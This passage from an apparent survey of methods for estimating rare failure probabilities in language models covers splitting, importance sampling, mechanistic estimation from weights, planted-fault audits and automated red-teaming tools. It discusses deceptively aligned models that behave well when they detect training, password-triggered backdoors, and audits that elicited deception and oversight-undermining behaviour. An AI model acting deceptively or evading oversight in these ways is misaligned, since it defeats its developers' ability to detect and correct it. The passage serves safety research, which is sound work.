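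In a test of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced answers of 637 tokens or more. Among prompts above that threshold, a tenth produced 1,267 tokens or more, and among those, 93% reached 20,000. Multiplying the three shares gives an estimate of 0.93%. Once an answer to these odd prompts passes about 1,300 tokens, it nearly always reaches the limit.

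The paper tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models that it could reach only through an online interface. These are some of the results for 20,000-token answers, all with the same surrogate:

| Model | Estimated probability | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 |
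| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. When Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 acted as its own surrogate, its estimated probability rose from 0.93% to 54.5%. The paper therefore warns that the figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are also unlike ordinary traffic. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

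Most of these events were not very rare. Of the 40 combinations of open model, surrogate and behaviour, 16 produced at least 20 failures in the first 200 prompts, so they needed no splitting. For four combinations, the paper compared five splitting runs with plain sampling, and the average splitting estimate fell within the plain-sampling interval in all four. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in this comparison.

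Estimates from single runs can be quite noisy. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated probability that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens was 0.39%, but a separate run put the probability of reaching 32,768 tokens at 0.76%. Every answer that reaches the higher limit also reaches the lower one, so if both runs used the same distribution of prompts, at least one estimate must be far from the true value.

Ties in the score can also make the estimate too low. If many prompts produce answers of the same length, far more than a tenth may meet the new threshold, but the method still multiplies by 0.1. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, so counting the second level as a factor of 0.1 would have made the estimate ten times too low. The paper gives no probability for that run and leaves the handling of ties to future work.

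### Tilting the distribution of answers

A researcher can also make extreme answers gradually more likely instead of setting thresholds. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They gave it one fixed opening about a rhinoceros in a forest and asked how often it would continue with text that scored as very hard to read on a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

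They sampled from a tilted distribution,

q(y) = π(y) e^(−λφ(y)) / Z,

where φ(y) is the readability score, λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores, which mean harder text. To draw from this distribution, Dorman and colleagues cut a story at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change according to its effect on the score. They did this for a series of increasing tilts. The weights depend on Z, which nobody knows in advance, but neighbouring tilts produce some of the same scores, and the overlap lets the researchers estimate Z for all of them together.

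Tilting and plain sampling each used about 420 million tokens. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million stories but few or none in the tails, whereas tilting reached probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller. Dorman and colleagues removed samples from tilts where separate runs had not converged on similar results. They also compared estimates from half of each run with those from the whole run. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers think these estimates are probably accurate only to the order of magnitude.

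Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times to form one enormous word, and the model assigned this repetition quite a high probability. The hardest texts did not contain sophisticated prose, so a person designing a proposal by hand might well have missed them by aiming for long sentences and difficult vocabulary.

Readability varies smoothly from one story to the next, which helps guide the sampler. But most answers from a safety-trained assistant contain no harm, so a yes-or-no judge would give the sampler almost no guidance. Dorman and colleagues suggest instead using a smoother score that correlates with the behaviour, such as one from a reward model.

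### What each method holds fixed

The four methods estimate different probabilities because they vary different things:

| Work | What varies | What stays fixed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The sampled answer | One request at a time | A judge flags harm |
| Dorman and colleagues | The sampled text | One prompt | Extreme readability or log-probability |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* | The prompt | An artificial distribution of prompts; for open models, always the most probable next token | A very long or repetitive answer |
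| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a problem | A uniform distribution over versions of the problem | A wrong majority vote |

The two methods that fix the prompt estimate an elicitation probability, so they will miss harm confined to a few rare queries unless someone chooses one of those queries. RARETRAP and the cross-entropy method search over inputs, so they might find such queries, but they can miss harm that occurs only by chance in a model's sampled answers. A model that always picks the most probable next token may never give an answer that it would give once in a hundred times when sampled.

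Majority voting hides chance failures in a similar way. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 20% of the time. With 16 votes, and ties counted as failures, the vote fails about 0.7% of the time. The 0.7% figure is the right one to use if the deployed system also votes, but if it gives a single answer that can do harm, the relevant figure is 20%.

Estimating p for an assistant that samples its answers requires accounting for variation in both the queries and the answers. A developer could draw queries from the test distribution, use importance sampling to estimate each query's elicitation probability, and average the results. Importance sampling here reduces the number of answers needed per query, but not the number of queries. If the risk is concentrated in a few unusual queries, the developer still has to draw enough queries to include them, or use a second proposal distribution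 that samples them more often.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give an estimate that is far too low, with a small apparent error. Suppose a model answering some query gives dangerous instructions openly with probability one in ten million and hides them inside a story with probability nine in ten million, so the total probability of a harmful answer, p, is one in a million. Under the proposal distribution, the model gives the instructions openly half the time but hides them in a story only once in a billion answers.

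A developer who draws 1,000 answers from this proposal will see about 500 open ones, each with a weight of two in ten million, and almost certainly no stories. The estimate will be about one in ten million, which is ten times too low, even though its apparent relative error will be 3%.

The estimator is still unbiased. If the developer repeated the whole experiment a million times, about one run would include a harmful story. That story would have a weight of 900, because the tested model is 900 times more likely than the proposal to produce it, and it would raise that run's estimate to about 0.9. This one high estimate would bring the average of the million runs up to the correct value. The true relative error is about 90,000%, but the developer can't detect this from a single run, because the apparent error is calculated from the same samples that missed the stories. If the proposal could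 not produce the stories at all, the estimator would be biased, and no number of samples would correct it.

Splitting can fail in the same way. If the prompts that lead to harmful stories have neighbours with ordinary scores, the early thresholds will probably eliminate those neighbours. All the later samples will then descend from prompts that lead to open instructions, and small changes to those prompts may never produce one that leads to a harmful story.

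Checking the weights is of little use here. The average weight of all the proposal's answers, including harmless ones, should be close to 1, and a large departure suggests a problem. But leaving out the stories changes that average by less than one millionth. Comparison with plain sampling helps only if failures are common enough to appear in the plain samples, and 10,000 plain samples would almost certainly contain neither form of harm.

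A more useful check is to collect harmful answers that people have found by other means, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) or incident reports, and calculate their probabilities under both the tested model and the proposal. This requires no new samples, only access to token probabilities. A single harmful story would be 900 times as likely under the tested model as under the proposal, which would show that the proposal neglects such answers. The check cannot reveal kinds of harm that nobody has found yet.

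A developer can also build several proposals using different methods, and Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as well as steering. If a second proposal often produced harmful stories, its estimate would be at least nine in ten million, and its disagreement with the first would reveal the problem. If the developer then drew half the samples from each proposal and calculated the weights from the mixture, the estimate would be about one in a million. Agreement between proposals is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all miss the same failures.

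Mixing in some samples from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues do, limits how much one sample can distort the estimate. If a tenth of the answers come from the tested model itself, no weight can exceed 10, so a rare story can no longer raise the estimate to 0.9. But the stories would still appear only about once in 11 million draws, and the estimate from 1,000 draws would almost always be ten times too low. Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a much looser limit. With equal shares, the weight can double at every token and reach about a million after 20 tokens.

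The mixture allows a valid upper confidence bound on harm that the developer has not seen, but the bound requires many samples. The learned part of the proposal may never produce that harm, so only the tenth of the samples that come from the tested model count towards the bound. By the rule of three, showing that unseen kinds of harm have a total probability of at most one in a million takes three million samples from the tested model, and therefore 30 million from the mixture. Importance sampling can make an estimate much more precise, but it cannot certify a low failure rate with fewer samples than plain sampling unless there is some further reason to believe that the proposal covers every important kind of failure.

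## Estimating failure probability from a model's internals

Importance sampling and splitting can estimate the probability of a failure only if they produce examples of it. If every sample is harmless, the estimate is zero, whether the true p is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate p without finding any failures, by looking inside the model. A developer has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can record its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates between input and output. The weights and the distribution of inputs together determine p, so in principle a developer could calculate p from them.

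Suppose a catastrophe detector flags an answer only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and that for each respect someone has found a feature (a pattern in the model's activations) that makes the answer extreme in that respect. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. That probability is too small to confirm by sampling, but a few thousand inputs would show how often each feature is active.

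The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If one input in a million contains a phrase that activates all 20 features together, p is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁴. The phrase would barely change how often each feature is active. Anyone making such an estimate has to find connections like this one in the network itself, because ordinary samples will not reveal them.

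### Doubts about adversarial training

Developers usually reduce rare failures through adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer cause this behaviour. The Alignment Research Center argues that this can leave other dangerous inputs in place. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, and attackers may search with more resources than the red team had. A model might also be "deceptively aligned", meaning that it behaves well on purpose whenever it detects signs that it is in training.

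Even a red team that finds nothing has some chance p of success on each attempt, and the Center wants to estimate p. A deceptively aligned model has to classify each input as training or real use. If it wrongly classifies an input as real use once in a trillion attempts, the red team will almost certainly never see it misbehave, but its p is still far higher than a benign model's. An estimate of p could be off by a large factor and still be useful, because the Center expects catastrophic actions to be too complex for a benign model to take by accident. To look for deceptively aligned models, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating p on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability.

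This argument is weaker for a model that waits for a signal no red team would produce by chance, such as a long password. It would guess wrong so rarely that even a very good estimator might not distinguish its p from zero.

### Passing a distribution through the network

A network is a chain of functions, each of which turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. The Alignment Research Center proposes to pass a whole distribution of inputs through this chain at once. The method starts with a description of the inputs, approximates the resulting distribution of activations in the first layer, and continues layer by layer. The catastrophe detector is also a network, so it forms the last few layers. The final distribution covers two outcomes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and its probability for "catastrophe" is the estimate.

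The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down, so at each layer the method replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family. One choice is the multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, which is fully described by the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying Gaussian activations by weights produces another Gaussian. But most layers also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the result is no longer Gaussian. The method approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.

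Approximating activations as Gaussian can work well for averages and badly for rare events. If an activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then after ReLU it has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the approximation matches both. The true probability that it exceeds 4 is about 32 in a million. Even after one layer, the approximation gives about 3.5 in ten billion, which is 90,000 times too low.

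The Center also describes a richer family that builds activations from many independent features. The method chooses these features by KL divergence, which is an average, so it tends to keep features that matter for typical inputs. It could leave out a feature for "lethality", which might be crucial to the probability of catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary behaviour. The Center calls finding a better measure a major open question. It reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

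### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton ran a comparison of this kind on a task with known answers. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in this experiment it always outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a chosen target token when its inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. The experiment used eight distributions, including random hexadecimal strings and English words in no sensible order. In each distribution, the random parts of an input are independent of one another.

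The three models had one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution that had been the top prediction for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Each estimator could use only about 65,536 model runs per target, so plain sampling would produce the target less than once on average.

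Two of the estimators search for inputs on which the model produces the target, and use them for importance sampling. Both rely on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the target's logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. MHIS can therefore make use of dependencies between tokens, for example when a model produces the target only if the last two tokens match.

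The other two extrapolate from activations or logits on ordinary inputs. Gaussian logit difference, a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls short of the winning one and uses the mean and spread of that gap to estimate how often it would close. Quadratic logit decomposition is more elaborate:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations for each. These are 512 numbers, which a last matrix turns into logits.
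2. Whiten the activations. This means subtracting the mean, then rescaling and mixing the 512 numbers so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token wins. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way for it to win.
4. Split each of the n whitened vectors into a, its part along the direction of that shortest vector, and b, everything else.
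5. Add every a to every b, which gives n² candidates. The estimate is the share of candidates for which the target wins.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion candidates, the same as the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used to measure the true frequencies. For a given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so after sorting the values of a, a computer can quickly count how many fall inside instead of checking every candidate.

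How much recombination helps depends on how much a and b each contribute to the rare output. If the output depends only on a being extreme, recombination doesn't help, because it creates no new values of a. If a and b are independent and contribute equally, the method needs only about 1/√p inputs, or 32,000 when p is one in a billion. If b contributes twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000.

### Which method won

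Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This is zero when q equals p and depends only on their ratio, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. It penalises underestimates more. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

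| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The comparison uses the best single guess in place of plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition at every model size, but even the best result for the largest model, a loss of 1.48, was imprecise. A method would get the same loss if every estimate were 3.8 times too low, or if every estimate were 11 times too high.

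When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more inputs, its estimates improved and then levelled off, still less accurate than those of the search methods. More inputs should remove the error caused by an uneven split between a and b, so they attribute the remaining error to the assumption that a and b are independent.

They still think methods that need no examples of failure could be useful. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone who recognises the hash function can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Training a model to reduce an estimate based on its activations could also lower the probability of failures that no search has found, whereas reducing an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which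 is adversarial training.

### Uncorrelated is not independent

Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. As a simplified example, suppose a and b are single numbers that are usually zero. Each is far above zero on one input in 2,000 and far below zero equally often, and the target token has the highest logit only when both are far above zero.

If a and b are never extreme on the same input, they are uncorrelated and the token never wins. If they are always extreme on the same inputs but with independent signs, they are also uncorrelated, and the token wins on one input in 4,000. Quadratic logit decomposition would estimate one in four million in both cases, because it uses only how often each part is extreme by itself.

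Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that language model activations have heavy tails and a few outlying dimensions, so dependence of this kind can survive whitening. On Wu and Hilton's task, they found that quadratic logit decomposition mostly overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

GA-AMLS applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. It fits a distribution to the whitened activations and draws a population of vectors from it. Each vector's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score is above zero. Between levels, the method moves the vectors in small random steps, using a gradient to direct them towards typical activations. Because it doesn't search through text, it avoids much of the difficulty that search methods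 have in finding suitable inputs.

The estimate now depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu fit each whitened coordinate with a curve that has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but they treat the coordinates as independent. They acknowledge that their approach makes this assumption explicit and easier to replace but does not remove it. They attribute some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to poorly fitted tails. The method can also count failures that could never happen, because it can include activations that no actual text would produce.

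### How the score changes the ranking

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often gave. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by passing each method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them. But they chose the curve using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real failure. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that can score the raw estimates:

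p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates compared with overestimates. When α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both have a loss of about 3.0. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero.

Any finite penalty for an estimate of zero is partly a choice. With α at 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion, and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. However, they report that the methods ranked in the same order when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

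With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Raising α to 2 increased the penalty for underestimates, and quadratic logit decomposition then beat GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate.

A developer worried about catastrophe would probably prefer the penalties at α = 2, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. But a method that usually overestimates does not provide an upper confidence bound, and nobody has shown how often its estimates would be too low on another model or for a different kind of failure. The comparison is also less reliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion is the model's output only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured frequency used as its true probability has a relative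 standard error of about 48%.

### Competing with random sampling

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton says that the team moved on to theoretical work with simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the conjecture behind that work, called the matching sampling principle. A network's mean output can be estimated by averaging k runs on random inputs, and the expected squared error is then the output's variance divided by k. The conjecture is that some algorithm, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, can use that structure to estimate the mean at least as accurately in about the time k runs take. The explanation could be as long as the list of weights and incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm has to use it.

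This reasoning has to be "mechanistic". The Center has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for each of 2ⁿ inputs, and the explanation so far gives an estimated average output of 0. If the algorithm then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, a sampling estimate of the average would be 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

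That makes sense for a network that might be deceptive, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that training shapes a model to look good to its developers and perhaps to fool them, so its good behaviour on checked inputs is weak evidence about its behaviour on other inputs. This concern does not apply to the process that generates the inputs, so a developer can safely use samples to learn, for example, how often people ask for homework help.

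The conjecture requires only that the method match sampling, because some networks contain parts with no pattern, which no explanation can shorten. The Center expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure to exploit. It plans to find that structure by monitoring training and recording each piece as it forms. Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough, since most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If building the explanation took as much computing as training, the total computing would double.

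### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. The weights are random, and the aim is to estimate one particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

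Their method extends the Gaussian approach described above. Besides means and covariances, it tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a way that is easy to calculate. For the nonlinear functions, the method uses a series of polynomials and drops the later terms. The dropped terms matter little in a wide network because the covariance between two different activations is small, but each activation's own variance is large enough that the method has to treat it more exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this more exact treatment and another adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

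They prove that for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling at the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

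Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by estimating the probability that a number in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network would exceed 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its relative error was below 30% for probabilities near two in a million. Plain sampling would need about six million samples for that precision. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about two in a hundred million.

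These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any single network, especially a trained one. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

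The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step. The Center had reported partial progress on trained networks in 2025, for a network with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the last set of weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

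A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that an explanation of a model would include the structure that matters most. A tendency to scheme against the developers might not affect the model's performance in training, so the explanation would have to include it reliably while leaving out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. Someone who had since rejoined the Center replied that the Center had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's returning executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

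### From single tokens to agents

The language-model experiments are much simpler than the failures that motivate them. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were a few dozen mostly random tokens, and the event was a single token that a simple filter could have blocked. A frontier agent might cause harm through thousands of tokens of planning and tool use, with each step depending on replies from other programs and people. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu test their methods on such behaviour, and Parulekar and Liu say their estimates do not certify safety.

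Estimating the probability also requires a description of the input distribution, and nobody has a formula for what users will ask. A developer could fit a generative model to real conversations and use that, but the estimate would miss any kind of input that the generative model leaves out.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define more complex events precisely. For example, the second model could check code written by the first model for bugs, and the event would be that its answer to whether there is a bug ends in "yes". An estimator would have to analyse both models together, across every token that either produces. Even a perfect estimate would include the second model's grading errors.

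## Searching for failures and training on what is found

Nobody can yet calculate a deployed assistant's failure probability, p, from its weights, so developers search for failures. People or programs try inputs that seem likely to cause harm, and the developer trains the model on the failures they find. Because the searcher chooses the inputs, the share that cause failures is not an estimate of p. If a thousand unusual questions all produced harmful answers, that would show little more than that p is above zero.

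If the search finds nothing, either the model seldom fails or the searcher is bad at finding its failures. To tell these apart, we need the search's power, which is the chance that it finds a fault if the model has one. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden fault. If a search with 90% power finds nothing, that probability drops to about 9%, but if the search has only 13% power, it drops to about 47%.

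To bound p itself, the developer needs to know K, the number of times more often the searcher's inputs cause failures than ordinary inputs do. Each attempt then causes a failure with probability Kp, so after m independent attempts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound on p of 3/(Km). If K is 1,000, three thousand attempts without a failure would give a bound of one in a million, which would take three million ordinary tests. But the developer can't estimate K from a search that finds no failures, and has to measure it some other way.

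### Planting failures to measure a search

A developer can measure a search's power by deliberately training a fault into a model and seeing how often searchers who don't know what the fault is can find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tests AI agents this way on a model with a hidden goal. A single agent with chat, data analysis and tools for inspecting the model's internals identified the goal in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. If a search with that power found nothing, a 50% probability that the model had such a goal would fall to about 37%.

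These percentages describe how often the agents solved one challenge. To measure a searcher's power over a range of faults, a developer has to plant many. If a searcher finds all 20 planted faults, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its power is at least 86% for faults like those 20.

It is hard to make planted faults resemble real ones. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent guessed from a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess. That habit appears in many conversations, so finding it doesn't show that the agent could find a recipe for poison that appears once in a million conversations. To measure how likely an agent is to find failures that rare, a developer has to plant equally rare ones, for example by tying them to a feature that one prompt in a million contains.

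Auditors find a planted fault more easily when researchers trained it into the model with synthetic documents than when they used demonstrations. Real faults arise from ordinary training, and nobody knows which kind of planted fault they resemble more.

### A predictor learned from weaker agents

In a simulator, researchers can sometimes run enough random tests to measure K directly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this for two kinds of agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough of its falls to learn where they occur would have taken far longer than training it.

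Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, and Uesato and colleagues assumed that they fell for related reasons. They trained a network on the records of those earlier runs to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the final agent on the one that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents of each kind:

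| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The saving was much smaller when Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor to estimate p. They drew starting conditions by importance sampling and measured how many episodes they needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true p. The humanoid took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold saving, and the saving for driving was 14-fold. An estimate has to cover every starting condition that contributes to p, whereas a search can concentrate on the few worst. The best proposal distribution draws each condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure probability,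 so it visits moderately risky conditions more often than a pure search would.

The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so it could not rank those 36. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version that was over three times more reliable than the one random testing would choose on average.

K ranged from 2,100 to 3,800 across the five humanoid agents. If a sixth agent passed 1,000 guided episodes and its K was also at least 2,100, p would be at most about 1.4 in a million. This bound assumes that the sixth agent fails in the same places as the others. Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

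Retraining the agent on the failures that the search found could easily break this assumption, because it removes the failures that the predictor can identify and may leave the rest. K could then fall below 1, in which case a guided search that finds no failures would be weaker evidence of safety than the same number of random tests that find none.

### Investigator models and propensity bounds

A language model's starting condition is a prompt, and ranking randomly drawn prompts covers only a tiny part of what users might write. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model, the investigator, to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour.

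Training an investigator on a rare behaviour is hard because almost every prompt it tries earns no reward. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets round this problem with a "propensity bound". According to 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab, *Transluce*, the method gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

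A bound of this kind uses a proposal model that shows the behaviour much more often than the tested model does. As in importance sampling, each of the proposal's answers y has a weight π(y)/q(y). If every answer from the proposal shows the behaviour, then

ln(elicitation probability) ≥ average of ln(π(y)/q(y)).

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is minus the KL divergence of the proposal from the tested model. If that divergence is 5 nats, the tested model shows the behaviour in at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its answers to the prompt.

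The bound can be loose. If half of the proposal's answers have a weight of 0.2 and half have a weight of 0.0002, the elicitation probability is at least 10%, but the bound gives only 0.6%. The bound is still useful for training. When a change to the prompt raises the elicitation probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, a few hundred ordinary samples will probably contain no failures before or after the change. But a tight bound would rise by 2.3 nats, so the investigator could see that the change helped.

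Transluce's investigators searched for realistic prompts in this way and found that open-weight models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to messages that seemed ordinary.

A propensity bound applies to one prompt, or to the set of prompts that the investigator writes. To turn it into a lower bound on p, a developer must multiply it by the share of real traffic that those prompts make up. If one exact prompt elicits the behaviour with probability 0.7% and makes up one query in ten billion, the developer can conclude only that p is at least seven in ten trillion. Schwettmann acknowledges that the search does not show how likely the situations it finds are in the real world, and suggests measuring this with real user data or simulated users.

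Searching for whole categories of query is one way to make the share larger and easier to measure. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches over category descriptions such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles". One model proposes categories, another writes realistic queries within each, and a third rates how badly the tested model's answers break a principle such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. A filter penalises queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

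Across seven models and 12 principles, both search algorithms found categories of questions that led to more frequent violations than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. For instance, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

If such a category makes up one query in 10,000 and a tenth of the answers break the principle, p is at least one in 100,000. Rahn and colleagues score categories by average rating instead of failure rate, so a developer has to judge new answers separately to calculate this lower bound. It can't serve as an upper bound because it leaves out failures outside the category.

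### What the rates from automated audits measure

Automated audits now produce many failure rates, which are easy to mistake for p. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses AI agents to test models in a wide range of scenarios, starting from instructions written by people. With 111 instructions, it elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misaligned behaviour from 14 frontier models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from one behaviour that a researcher specifies, automatically generates scenarios for it, and measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. In a planted-failure test, *Bloom* reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

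The frequency in such an audit is a share of the scenarios the tool generated, so it depends on the tool as well as the model. *BLOOM-WILT* adds a stronger search to the same procedure. With this search, the average presence of encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, rose from 51% to 100%, although the model had not changed. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the rates from one of its own searches. The scenarios often contained details suited to the models it was working with at the time, so a lower rate for another model might only mean that nobody had found the right version of the scenario for that model.

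The results also depend on the grader. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,300 patterns of strange or harmful behaviour elicited from six open-weight models. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Automated search often exploited gaps in the judge model's written rules. For example, an early version of the rules for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People reviewed what each search found, and an AI agent revised the rules until the judge and the reviewers agreed consistently.

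Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. These are rates for selected prompts, and the search is good at finding prompts where the rate is high. A behaviour that occurred once in a million answers to *every* prompt would have no high-rate prompt to find, so it would probably not appear in the catalogue.

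### Redwood's attempt to remove every injury

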